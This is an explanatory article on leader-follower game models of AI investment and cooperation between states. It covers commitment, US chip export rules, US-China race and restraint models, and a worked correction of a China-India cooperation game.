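# Leader-follower game models of AI investment and international cooperation

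## What a leader-follower game is

A leader-follower game is a mathematical model in which one party moves first and a second party sees that move before choosing its own. Economists developed such games to study competition between firms. When the games are applied to artificial intelligence, the parties are states. The state that is ahead in AI might spend heavily on it, share its technology, or keep the technology to itself. The question is then how other states will respond and whether the first state should have foreseen it.

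In these models, the leader is the state that moves first, and a follower is a state that sees the leader's move before choosing its own. The state ahead in AI capability is instead usually called the frontrunner, and the state behind is called the laggard. The frontrunner is often the leader, but a laggard is the leader if it publicly binds itself to a rule on AI before the frontrunner has decided anything.

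### Two states with two moves each

The players of a game are the parties that make choices. In this example, they are two states, a leader and a follower. The leader either offers its AI technology to the follower or withholds it. The follower either joins (seeks cooperation with the leader) or goes alone (does its own research). These choices give four possible outcomes. Each state assigns each outcome a payoff, a number that ranks how good the outcome is for that state. The table lists the leader's payoff first.

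| | Follower joins | Follower goes alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader offers** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Leader withholds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The numbers are arbitrary, but they fit a plausible story. Independent research is worth 2 to the follower whatever the leader does. Joining is worth more if the leader shares its technology and less if it does not, because the follower then ties its programme to a partner that gives nothing back. The leader's best outcome (4) is for the follower to join without the leader sharing anything, and its worst (1) is to share its technology when the follower does not join.

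A best reply is the choice that gives a player its highest payoff, given what the other players do. A set of choices is a Nash equilibrium when each choice is a best reply to the others, so that no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Roger Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009) gives the basic reason for looking for a Nash equilibrium. If all the players expected an outcome that was not an equilibrium, at least one of them would do better by departing from it, so they could not all keep expecting it.

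Suppose first that the two states choose simultaneously, so that neither sees the other's choice before making its own and "leader" is only a label. If the follower joins, the leader gets 4 by withholding and 3 by offering. If the follower goes alone, the leader gets 2 by withholding and 1 by offering. So the leader withholds in either case. The follower can work this out, and against a leader that withholds it prefers going alone (2) to joining (1). In the only Nash equilibrium, the leader withholds and the follower goes alone. Each state gets 2, although each would get 3 if the leader offered and the follower joined.

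Now suppose the leader moves first and the follower sees its move. Backward induction solves such a game by starting from the last move and working back to the first. The follower moves last. If the leader has made an offer, the follower joins, because it gets 3 by joining and 2 by going alone. If the leader has withheld, the follower goes alone, because it gets 2 that way and 1 by joining. The leader can work this out in advance, so it knows it will get 3 if it offers and 2 if it withholds. It therefore offers, and the follower joins. This is the Stackelberg equilibrium, the outcome when the leader picks its best move knowing how the follower will reply.

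The payoffs are the same in both versions. The leader still prefers 4 to 3, but it cannot get 4 once the follower can see what it is joining. Within the model, the leader should therefore have foreseen the reply. This assumes that the leader knows the follower's payoffs and that the follower calculates correctly. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960), which helped bring game theory into the study of international conflict, defended the assumption of rational players as productive for building theory, but warned that the results might be either a good approximation of real behaviour or a caricature.

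### From firms to states

The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg published the original leader-follower model in 1934, in a book on markets with few sellers, translated into English as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2011). Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 analysis of two rival sellers became the standard model of firms choosing their output simultaneously. In von Stackelberg's model, one firm sets its output and the other adjusts to it. The German verb he used for what the adjusting firm does, *sich richten*, roughly means to orientate oneself by something, and an early reviewer translated it as "to follow".

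In the textbook version, the two firms have equal costs and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. The leader chooses a large output, and the follower, seeing less room left in the market, produces less than it otherwise would. In *Bowley Duopoly under Vertical Relations*, Tohru Wako and Hiroshi Ohta show that, with two retailers, the leader sells twice as much as the follower and makes twice the profit. Moving second hurts the follower here, whereas in the technology game above the follower benefited from having a leader to watch. Whether the follower gains or loses from moving second therefore depends on the payoffs.

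Von Stackelberg himself doubted that the arrangement could last. He argued that because the follower earns less, neither firm will accept that role for good, and the one that gave way will eventually try again to dominate. In Wako and Ohta's calculation, if both firms produce the leader's quantity because each wrongly expects the other to give way, the retailers' margin falls to zero and neither earns anything. Calling one player the leader assumes that somebody has already won the contest over who leads, and between two great powers that contest may be most of what needs explaining.

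Trade economists and Thomas Schelling both applied the idea to relations between states. Wako and Ohta point to 1985 work by the trade economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer, in which a government's subsidy to its own firms produces a similar relation between rivals in different countries. Schelling, who approached the idea through the nuclear arms race, was less interested in who happened to move first than in what a player could do to make its move count as first.

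### Why the leader's power lies in commitment

The leader's offer in the technology game changed the outcome only because the leader could not take it back. If the leader had merely announced the offer, it could still have changed its mind after the follower joined. It would have had a reason to, since withholding from a partner that has already joined gives it a payoff of 4 instead of 3. The follower would expect this, so it would ignore the announcement and go alone, and both states would again get 2.

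The leader in von Stackelberg's market faces the same temptation. Jiang, Wei and Xue (2024), in *Stackelberg Games with the Third Party*, consider a leader that announces its output, waits for the follower to plan around the announcement, and then produces a different amount. The leader gains most by producing a quarter less than it announced, which raises its profit by an eighth. In a game played once, a rational leader would do this, so a rational follower would not believe the announcement. They propose that an outside body monitor the leader and penalise it for departing from what it announced.

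A commitment is a move that others can see and that its maker cannot easily undo. Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind ...", and his best-known illustration is a man who wants to buy a house. The house is worth $20,000 to him. Saying "I will pay no more than $16,000" achieves nothing, because the seller knows what it is worth to him and that he would pay more if pressed. Suppose he instead makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth. Once he shows the seller the bet, the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale, so the buyer has gained by making it worse for himself to pay more.

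Schelling treats a commitment as a penalty that a player attaches to every course of action except the one it has promised. The penalty only has to exceed what the player would gain by breaking its word. In the technology game that gain is 1, the difference between 4 and 3, so if the payoffs are read as amounts and not just as rankings, any penalty above 1 makes the leader's offer believable. The penalty could come from a treaty clause, the loss of a deposit, or damage to the state's reputation with other partners.

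The other side must also learn of the commitment before it acts. Schelling imagines two parties who bargain by letter, where a signed offer binds its author before the other party has read it. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, both may be bound to incompatible demands. He therefore treats the power to commit as equivalent to having the first move, regardless of who acts first in time. A state that reveals a secret programme only after the other side has acted is not a leader, and a follower that could bind itself before the leader acted would be the leader.

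Threats fit the same pattern, except that a threat commits a player to a reply. The player commits to responding to the other side's misbehavior in a way that it would prefer not to when the time comes. The Nash equilibrium test is too weak to rule out threats that a player would not carry out. Suppose the follower in the technology game declares a policy of self-reliance, under which it will go alone even if the leader offers. If the leader believes this, it withholds, because it gets 2 from withholding and only 1 from offering. Once the leader withholds, going alone is the follower's best reply, so the declaration is never tested. Neither state can gain by changing only its own plan, so this is a Nash equilibrium of the sequential game, even though the follower is bluffing and would join if the leader made an offer.

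Reinhard Selten, a German economist, supplied the missing requirement, subgame perfection, in 1965. The players' plans must form a Nash equilibrium in every part of the game that could be played on its own, including parts the players never expect to reach. A threat fails this condition if the player who made it would not carry it out when the time came. In small games where everyone sees every earlier move, backward induction applies the condition automatically, because at each point it allows only the choice the player would really make there. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), a background paper to that year's economics prize, credits Schelling's analysis of commitment with inspiring Selten's concept. Eric Maskin, also an economics laureate, writes in an endorsement of von Stackelberg's translated book that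 the 1934 model anticipated the concept by many years.

The Academy's paper also gives an example in which two countries dispute a piece of territory, and each can mobilise its army or refrain. If both mobilise, war is likely, and war is the worst outcome for both. If neither does, they probably divide the territory peacefully. If only one mobilises, it takes everything without a fight. Suppose that, before either acts, Country 1 can either renounce mobilisation or commit itself to mobilise if, and only if, Country 2 does. If it renounces mobilisation, Country 2 mobilises and takes the territory. If it makes the commitment, Country 2 refrains, because mobilising would probably lead to war and refraining would probably lead to agreement. Country 1 therefore makes the commitment, and neither army mobilises. The commitment has to be binding, because Country 2 knows that if it mobilised, a Country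 1 that was still free to choose would give up the territory rather than fight.

### Discouraging a rival or provoking it

When states choose how much to invest in research, the leader needs to know whether investing more will lead the follower to invest less or more. Two states' investments are strategic substitutes if more investment by one makes the other want to invest less, and strategic complements if it makes the other want to invest more.

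Firms' outputs in von Stackelberg's market are substitutes, so the leader profits from choosing a large output first. According to the Academy's paper, economists including Michael Spence and Avinash Dixit extended this point to investment in the late 1970s. A firm may build an expensive plant with low running costs, even if this raises its average costs, because the plant commits it to a high output and makes its competitors less aggressive. A government that builds a great deal of computing capacity early, hoping that others will conclude they cannot catch up, is using the same strategy.

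The bet fails if investments are complements, because the follower then responds to more spending by spending more itself. A leader that wants to discourage its rival would then do better to invest less than it otherwise would. But complements can also help. In a game of Myerson's, two players each choose to be friendly or aggressive. They get 50 each if both are friendly and 20 each if both are aggressive. If only one is friendly, that player gets 0 and the aggressor gets 40. Each therefore wants to match the other. If they move simultaneously, mutual friendliness and mutual aggression are both Nash equilibria, and the players may well end up in the worse one. If one player could move first and be seen doing so, it would choose to be friendly, and the other would match it, since 50 is more than 40. Similarly, if one state's spending on, say, safety research makes another's more worthwhile,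 a leader may have reason to spend more than it would if its spending didn't influence the other state.

### The order of work

To build a model of this kind, the modeller first chooses the players, such as China and India in one published model, their possible moves, and what each player can see before choosing. The modeller then sets the payoffs, which deserve more suspicion than the mathematics because one change in how a country ranks the outcomes can turn peace into probable war. In the territorial dispute described in the Academy's paper, for example, both sides mobilise if a country would find the humiliation of giving way worse than war.

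After setting the payoffs, the modeller solves the game backward from the last move, by comparing payoffs when there are two choices or using a little calculus when the choice is an amount of money. Complications such as more followers, a danger that all the states share, or doubt about what the other side wants are worth adding only after this. It is best to add them one at a time, so that the modeller can tell which one changed the answer. Finally, the modeller tests the model, first by checking whether any state would gain from breaking the predicted agreement, and then by comparing the model's assumptions and predictions with what states have done.

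## Choosing the players, the moves and who goes first

The technology game started with two states and a leader already chosen. For a real case, the modeller has to pick the players and their moves, and then work out who can act first. These choices often determine the answer.

### States, firms or blocs

The obvious players are the United States and China, because no other country can match them in AI. In *The Great AI Game*, Späth (2026) concludes that no other state can realistically secure independent access to all the inputs AI needs, such as specialised chips, energy and skilled people, however much it spends. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems (the most capable models).

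A two-player model of this kind leaves out nearly every state in the world, and Späth thinks the others are in a different contest. For the United States and China, reaching the frontier first matters most. Other states can get AI that is good enough for their purposes without building frontier models, so they choose between forms of what he calls managed dependency. Their situation is closer to the technology game than the great-power contest is, because a middle power decides whether to join a frontrunner and can often see the terms first.

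In this version, "going alone" mostly means running models that somebody else has published. Most states cannot train a rival model because, by Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, the cost of staying at the leading edge grows two- to three-and-a-half-fold each year. Their payoff from going alone therefore depends on the publisher continuing to publish. Joining is also risky, since a frontrunner can withdraw what it has shared. In June 2026, for example, a US directive led to the suspension of foreign access to two leading models.

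Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend that smaller states pool their resources regionally. A modeller can treat such a bloc as one player if its members have already agreed how to split the costs and benefits. If they haven't, the bargaining inside the bloc may matter more than the game between the bloc and the leader.

Firms can also be players. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2022) sets up a game between AI companies and a regulator. The company chooses a strategy π, covering everything from investment to deployment, to maximise its return, J. The regulator chooses rules ω to minimise L, the loss from AI's risks. If the company leads, it picks π to maximise J(π, ω\*(π)), where ω\*(π) is the regulator's best reply to π. If the regulator leads, it picks ω to minimise L(π\*(ω), ω), where π\*(ω) is the company's best reply to ω. The two orders usually give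 different equilibria.

Zhang and colleagues want companies to lead in ordinary civil uses, where regulators struggle to foresee the technology's direction and a mistake does little harm, as when an online shop recommends the wrong product. They want the regulator to lead in medicine, finance, driving and military uses, where a mistake may be irreversible and the company doesn't bear all the harm. They also want the regulator to lead for any system above a set capability threshold. These are recommendations, whereas a model meant to predict behaviour has to use the actual order of moves, in which a regulator that writes its rules after the product is on sale is a follower.

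Even in a game between states, a government is a single player only to the extent that it can steer its companies and keep to one policy across elections.

### How far apart the countries stood in late 2026

The modeller also needs to know which state is ahead and by how much. The best recent figures measure how long open-weight AI models take to catch up with closed ones. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, to itself. Since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones American, the lag is also a rough measure of the gap between the two countries.

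*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind a closed model from the American company Anthropic. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, had a lag of 177 days. Kimi's lag had been 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. These lags grow by a day every day until a better open model appears, so a single measurement depends a good deal on its date.

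The gap in cybersecurity was wider. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the leading open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind in October 2026, compared with Epoch's May estimate of an average of four months for general ability. The UK's AI Security Institute tested two other Chinese models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

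Even when the lag is only a few months, the models can differ greatly in what they can do. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American test of an earlier Kimi model, K3, in July 2026. The testers gave it 41 known flaws in browser software to exploit. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choosing. The best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41, although the testers had switched off those models' safeguards.

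On public evidence, the United States was the frontrunner by roughly three to seven months. Raschka points out that laboratories on either side may have had better unreleased models. Even taken at face value, this lead is shorter than the time it usually takes to plan and build a large data centre, so a state can be ahead in models and still be second to commit to the next round of investment.

The same figures measure a middle power's outside option, which is what it gets if it refuses the leader's terms. It can run models close to the frontier of a few months ago, as long as Chinese firms keep publishing them. Späth calls this the "rubber-band dynamic" and treats it as the main reason advanced AI stays within reach of second-tier states.

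### Which moves count as first moves

A leader's move has to be visible to the follower and hard to undo. If neither state has such a move, the game is simultaneous, even if one of them acts months before the other. Here is how four candidate moves compare.

| Move | Can the other side see it? | Can its maker undo it cheaply? |
|---|---|---|
| Building a data centre | Yes, but not what runs inside | No, most of the money is gone |
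| Publishing model weights | Yes | No, others keep their copies |
| Issuing a chip export rule | Yes | Yes, by issuing another rule |
| Making a pledge | Yes | Yes, unless breaking it carries a penalty |

A large data centre is visible in satellite images, and its owner cannot recover most of the money spent on it. Building one therefore commits the owner to having computing capacity, but not to any particular use of it. The owner can train a military system there one year and rent the machines to foreign customers the next. A follower that sees the building must still guess its purpose, so it observes only part of the leader's move, which complicates the analysis.

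Published weights are the hardest of the four to take back. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compares ways of releasing a model that has both harmful and defensive uses. A developer that offers access through its own servers can monitor users and cut them off, but nobody can recall weights that others have copied. Commey's model assumes that the laboratory can commit to the release policy it announces. This assumption is safe once the weights are out, but it is much stronger for access through a server. In the technology game, a leader that shares its model only through its own servers can withdraw access once the follower has joined, which raises the leader's payoff from 3 to 4.

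But publishing the weights gives them to everyone, including a follower that goes alone. In the original game, going alone was worth 2 to the follower whatever the leader did. If the leader's model is free to download, going alone might be worth 3 or more, and then the offer, though believable, gives the follower no reason to join.

Pledges are the weakest candidate for the leader's move. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Each government had its own reasons for wanting this, so the statement probably changed little about what either would do. Some proposals do not aim for a binding move. Brookings, for example, recommends regular talks between American and Chinese technical experts on AI risk, in which neither side gives something up in return for action by the other. In a model, talks like these affect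 what the players know about the game but do not make either player a leader.

### US chip rules from 2022 to 2026

Chip export rules are harder to classify because they have legal force and look like commitments. They are also the most direct action the United States has taken against China's AI industry.

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require licences for sales to China of chips above certain limits on computing power and connection speed, and of equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia, the dominant American maker of AI chips, responded as a follower would, by selling China the A800 and the H800, versions of its best chips with connections slow enough to fall under the limit. In October 2023 the department rewrote the limits to cover those chips, and Nvidia designed another, the H20, to comply with the new limits.

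In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended chip licensing to most of the world. Close allies could buy freely, most other countries faced caps, and China remained shut out. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

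Policy on the H20 changed even faster. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, which in practice stopped sales. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue in return. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip that the 2023 limits had kept out, for a 25% share. In January 2026 the Commerce Department loosened its licensing policy to match.

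The Diffusion Rule lasted four months and the block on the H20 lasted three, which is a poor record for a commitment. Permissions to sell were not very convincing either. After H20 sales resumed, Chinese authorities discouraged local companies from buying the chip, citing security concerns, and customers that had just seen their supply stop and restart had another reason to look elsewhere.

Some parts of the policy were more stable. The controls on chipmaking equipment survived the change of president, and when Trump allowed sales of the H200 to China, he still excluded Nvidia's newest generation of chips. A modeller could reasonably treat the equipment controls as a commitment and the rules on particular chips as something the United States can revise after seeing China's reply.

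The chip rules were so easy to reverse partly because they hurt American firms. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* notes that chipmakers such as Intel and Qualcomm earned more revenue in China than in the United States, and that the industry's main association warned that the controls might harm it without helping national security. China could also retaliate with export controls of its own. Keeping its promise therefore hurt the United States, whereas Schelling's house buyer had made it expensive to break his word.

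The government also changed. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) describes the Trump administration as more willing than its predecessor to accept commercial dealings between American and Chinese AI providers. In the model, this means the player's payoffs changed partway through the game. Anyone who uses a chip rule as the leader's move should therefore explain what would make the rule hard to reverse, or let the leader move again after the follower responds.

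### Letting the players choose when to move

Even when binding moves are available, the modeller should be able to justify who goes first. Jonathan Hamilton and Steven Slutsky's *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly Games* (1990) makes timing part of the game. In one version, each of two firms announces whether it will act early or late, and has to stick to that. If they pick different times, the early firm leads and the other follows; otherwise they move simultaneously. The modeller solves the game for each order of play, then checks which timing each player would choose.

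Suppose two firms have no costs and sell at a price equal to 12 minus their combined output. If they choose output simultaneously, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one leads, it produces 6 and earns 18, while the follower produces 3 and earns 9. Each firm is therefore better off acting early, whatever the other does. It earns 18 instead of 16 if its rival waits, and 16 instead of 9 if its rival also acts early. Under these rules both act early, so neither leads or follows. This is consistent with von Stackelberg's doubt that a firm would accept the follower's role for long.

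Hamilton and Slutsky show that, in general, a leader emerges in this version only if the other player would rather follow than move simultaneously. The technology game meets this condition, because each state gets 3 if the frontrunner makes a binding choice first and 2 if they move simultaneously. If the laggard goes first, it knows that the frontrunner will withhold from a partner that has already joined, so it goes alone and each state again gets 2. Both states therefore do best when the frontrunner acts early and the laggard waits.

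But states usually cannot bind themselves to a date. Hamilton and Slutsky's other version may fit them better, because in it a player can go first only by actually making its move. Either of the two firms above could then end up as leader. They could also move simultaneously, but only by following plans that never do better than waiting and sometimes do worse. The theory therefore predicts that one firm will lead, but not which one, and a modeller would need an outside fact, such as a budget cycle or an election, to identify the leader.

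A frontrunner may also prefer to go second. Avinash Dixit and Barry Nalebuff, in *Thinking Strategically* (1991), give the example of sailing races, where the boat in front often copies the boat behind. If both take the same course, they get the same wind and the leader stays ahead.

The same logic could apply to research. Suppose each state must choose one of two approaches to AI. The frontrunner has a 90% chance of staying ahead if both choose the same approach, but a 60% chance if they choose differently, since the laggard's approach may turn out to be better. If the frontrunner moves second, it copies the laggard and has a 90% chance. If it moves first, the laggard picks the other approach and the frontrunner's chance is 60%. If neither can see the other's choice, each should choose at random, which gives the frontrunner a 75% chance. Both states therefore prefer to move second. If they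 can only move early or late, both choose late and end up moving simultaneously.

The real contest may not look like this, because a laboratory can often pursue several approaches at once and then has less need to watch what the other side picks. But the example is a reason not to treat the frontrunner as the leader by default.

### Two models without a leader

Many models of the contest between the United States and China have no leader. Two from 2026 have nearly opposite conclusions.

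Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the American research organisation RAND, starts with a prisoner's dilemma played once. In this game, each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. In Root's version, mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium the two countries sabotage each other. Root then adds three features that each make the rivalry worse: "wonder weapons" that an AI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. A final extension, a build-up of dangers such as misuse and loss of control, is the only one that could create conditions for cooperation.

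In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue instead that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state.

A difference in one payoff is enough to produce a disagreement like this. Suppose each state can either restrain its AI programme or race. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from either paper.

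| | Other state restrains | Other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3 | 1 |
| **Race** | x | 2 |

Here x is the value of racing while the other side holds back. If x is 4, racing is better in both columns, and the states are in a prisoner's dilemma like the one Root starts from. If x is below 3, a state that expects the other to hold back does best by holding back too, so mutual restraint is a Nash equilibrium. Anyone who argues that restraint is rational in a game played once has to hold that x is below 3. The alternative is to change the game, for example with an agreement that punishes whoever breaks it.

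Even when x is low, restraint is not guaranteed, because mutual racing is also an equilibrium. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each on their own. An essay in Fortune (2026) argues that global AI competition is closer to a stag hunt than to a race. The choice then depends on how much each side trusts the other. If a state thinks the other will restrain with probability q, restraining gives it 3q + (1 − q) on average and racing gives it xq + 2(1 − q). For x below 3, restraint is at least as good when q is at least 1/(4 − x). That threshold is one half if x is 2 and two thirds if x is 2.5. Wagman (2026) also argues, in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

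An article from the Lowy Institute sets out the view that the winner gets supremacy to itself while everybody shares the risk of extinction, so both sides feel compelled to race even if they know the technology is unsafe. This view supports a high x, the payoff from racing alone. *The Selfish Moratorium*, which summarises a 2026 paper by Roussel and colleagues, argues that racing is not always the dominant strategy and that under some conditions self-interest favours a moratorium. The two views differ mostly on the size of the prize and the danger, which game theory cannot determine.

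Whether adding a leader helps also depends on the value of x. Suppose one state moves first and visibly restrains itself in a way it cannot undo. If x is 2, the other state restrains itself too, as the second player matched the first one's friendliness in Myerson's game. If x is 4, the other state races and the leader gets 1. A leader that foresees this will race, so the outcome is the same as without a leader.

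When x is high, the leader also has to change the follower's payoffs. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. In his view, the United States must therefore be prepared to threaten throttling, which it would give up in exchange for a mutual deal on pacing. In the table, a threat to reduce China's payoff from racing by more than 1 would be enough, provided the United States had already bound itself to restraint. China would also have to believe the threat, and the reversals over the H20 and the H200 give it reason for doubt.

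## Solving the choice between cooperation and independent research

The payoffs in the technology game were invented. To model two actual countries, a modeller has to justify each number and then solve the game for the right order of moves. *Game-Theoretic Framework for International AI Cooperation* (Wu, 2025) tries to do this with China as the state ahead in AI and India as the state behind. The short conference paper uses assumed numbers, but its game is small enough to solve by hand in every order of play. The published solution contains a mistake that is easy to make.

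### The payoffs and the reasons for them

China either offers India cooperation on AI or withholds its technology, which Wu calls monopoly. India either joins or goes alone.

| Outcome | India's payoff | China's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| China offers, India joins | 5 | 6 |
| China withholds, India joins | 3 | 8 |
| China offers, India goes alone | 4 | 10 |
| China withholds, India goes alone | 4 | 7 |

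India does best when China offers to cooperate and India accepts. Chinese help speeds up India's research, which improves education and medicine at home and wins India a larger share of the world market. India pays a patent fee, but Wu assumes it is small compared with these gains. Independent research is slower but avoids the fee, and it gives India a payoff of 4 whatever China does. India does worst when it seeks cooperation and China refuses, because it has spent money and effort on negotiations instead of research.

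China's worst outcome is successful cooperation. China earns the fee and some goodwill, but India gains the same technology and takes a large part of China's market, and China loses ground to other leading AI countries. If China withholds the technology, it keeps its advantage. Its payoff is then 8 if India wasted effort seeking cooperation, and 7 if India put everything into its own research and became a slightly stronger competitor. China's best outcome, worth 10, is to make an offer that India turns down, because, according to Wu, the offer makes China look open and inclusive, which helps its diplomacy and trade, while China keeps the technology to itself.

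Wu acknowledges that the values are "only based on the theory" and suggests that data on GDP and market shares would make them more valid. Wu also sets every Chinese payoff above every Indian one, because China has the larger market and the stronger technology. This ranking does not affect the solution, because each state compares only its own payoffs. Subtracting 5 from all of China's payoffs, for example, would leave every choice unchanged.

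China's payoff of 10 when it offers cooperation and India goes alone is hard to defend. China hands over nothing in that case, just as it would if it had made no offer, yet its payoff without an offer is only 7. The rejected offer is therefore worth 3 to China purely as a gesture, while getting India to waste part of its research budget is worth only 1.

China makes public offers of this kind. Kapoor and Saad report that at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping urged countries to cooperate on AI and presented China's open-source models as a help to developing countries. China has also created an international body for AI cooperation, WAICO. Kapoor and Saad expect China to use WAICO to influence global AI governance, and they think many developing countries may soon turn to China. China would presumably gain that influence through the countries that accept its offers,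 which is a reason to give an accepted offer a higher value than it has in this game.

The gesture may also impress no one. Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, argues that a state's reputation for keeping its word depends on outside observers, who judge whether it responded as it had promised. If India refuses, observers never see China honour the offer. They would also have reason to doubt that China would have honoured it, since once India has joined, China gets 8 by withholding and 6 by sharing. A refused offer could still earn some goodwill, but it is much less clear that it should be China's best outcome, so it is worth tracking which results depend on the payoff of 10.

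### Where the published solution goes wrong

Wu uses the heading "Stackelberg Game Framework" but never says who moves first, and the calculation that follows is for a simultaneous game.

In the simultaneous game, no pair of definite choices is a Nash equilibrium, because one state would always rather switch. If China offers and India joins, China would rather withhold. If China withholds, India would rather go alone. If India goes alone, China would rather offer, and then India would rather join. The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, where each state chooses at random with particular probabilities. Governments rarely set technology policy at random, but the probabilities can also represent what each state expects the other to do.

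Let p be the probability that China offers and q the probability that India joins. Each choice then has an average payoff:

- India joins: 5p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 2p
- India goes alone: 4
- China offers: 6q + 10(1 − q) = 10 − 4q
- China withholds: 8q + 7(1 − q) = 7 + q

A state is willing to choose at random only if both choices give it the same expected payoff. For India this requires 3 + 2p = 4, so the probability p that China offers is 1/2. For China it requires 10 − 4q = 7 + q, so the probability q that India joins is 3/5. In equilibrium, India gets 4 on average and China gets 7.6. Cooperation succeeds 30% of the time, but India gains nothing from it overall because its attempts to join fail just as often.

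Each country's probability is thus the one that leaves the other country indifferent. Wu correctly writes China's average payoff as 3p − 5pq + q + 7. China controls p, so its best reply depends on how this payoff changes with p. The rate of change is 3 − 5q, which is zero when q is 3/5. Wu instead differentiates with respect to q, which India controls, and gets 1 − 5p. This is zero when p is 1/5, and Wu concludes that China's payoff is at its maximum there.

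But a 1/5 chance of an offer cannot be part of an equilibrium. Joining would then give India 3.4 on average, so India would always go alone, and China would do better to offer every time.

The derivative does show whether China wants India to join. If China offers more than one time in five, it wants India to stay away. India, if there is any chance it will join, always wants China to offer more often. So Wu is right that the two countries' interests conflict, even though the equilibrium is wrong.

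At a probability of 1/5, China averages 7.6 whether India joins or not, and no other probability guarantees it as much. This is China's maximin strategy, which suits a player whose opponent is trying to harm it. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, note that this fear is reasonable in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, but not in other games. India is trying to increase its own payoff, which sometimes benefits China as well.

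Even the corrected probabilities deserve little trust, because they depend on the size of the payoffs, not just their order. If a refused offer were worth 20 to China instead of 10, the order would be the same, but India would join with probability 13/15 instead of 3/5.

### Solving the game in sequence

Now suppose China moves first and India sees its choice. If China offers, India joins, because it gets 5 from joining and 4 from going alone, and China gets 6. If China withholds, India goes alone, because it gets 4 from going alone and 3 from joining, and China gets 7. China therefore withholds, since 7 is more than 6, and India goes alone. This is the game's Stackelberg equilibrium with China as leader.

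If India moves first, it goes alone. Joining would give India 3, because China would then withhold. Going alone gives India 4, because China then makes an offer, which gives China 10 instead of 7.

China would rather move second, because it then gets 10, compared with 7.6 in the simultaneous game and 7 if it moves first. But this preference depends on the doubtful payoff, which is least believable here because China is making an offer to a country that has already committed to refusing. India also has no clear reason to agree to go first, since it gets 4 in all three versions. Leonardos and Melolidakis think nobody has conclusively settled how to decide which player leads in games like these.

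If the follower would join when offered cooperation and go alone otherwise, the leader can bring about only two outcomes: successful cooperation or independent research without an offer. It makes an offer only if cooperation is worth more to it. In the China–India game with China moving first, cooperation is worth 6 to China and withholding is worth 7, so China withholds. In the technology game, the corresponding values were 3 and 2, so the leader made an offer.

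The leader's other two payoffs do not affect this result. China would withhold whether a refused offer was worth 50 to it or nothing, because it knows that India would accept. This makes the prediction for a Chinese first move more robust than the others. It requires that India's ranking is right and that China would lose more from a stronger Indian competitor than it would gain in fees and goodwill.

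### Committing to a probability

So far the leader has made a definite choice, but it may do better by committing to a probability. In *Randomization of Promises and Threats*, a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) writes that "a promise is costly when it succeeds", so a player that promises more than it needs to must give up the excess when the promise works. If the favour cannot be divided, the player can promise a chance of it instead.

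In the technology game, for example, if the leader offers with probability p, the follower gets 3p + (1 − p) on average by joining and 2 by going alone, so it joins if p is above 1/2. A leader that offers with probability 0.51 still gets a partner. The leader's average payoff rises from 3 to 3.49, while the follower's falls from 3 to 2.02, barely more than the 2 it would get alone.

Conitzer (2016) works through a very similar game in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* and sets out a general method. For each of the follower's possible replies, the modeller finds the leader's best probability among those that produce that reply, then compares the results across replies. The China–India game has two replies to check.

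- India joins if p is at least 1/2. China then gets 8 − 2p, which is at most 7.
- India goes alone if p is at most 1/2. China then gets 7 + 3p, which is at most 8.5.

China should therefore offer with a probability just under 1/2. India still goes alone and gets 4, while China gets nearly 8.5. China's promise is just too small to persuade the other side, unlike the promise in Schelling's case, which is just big enough.

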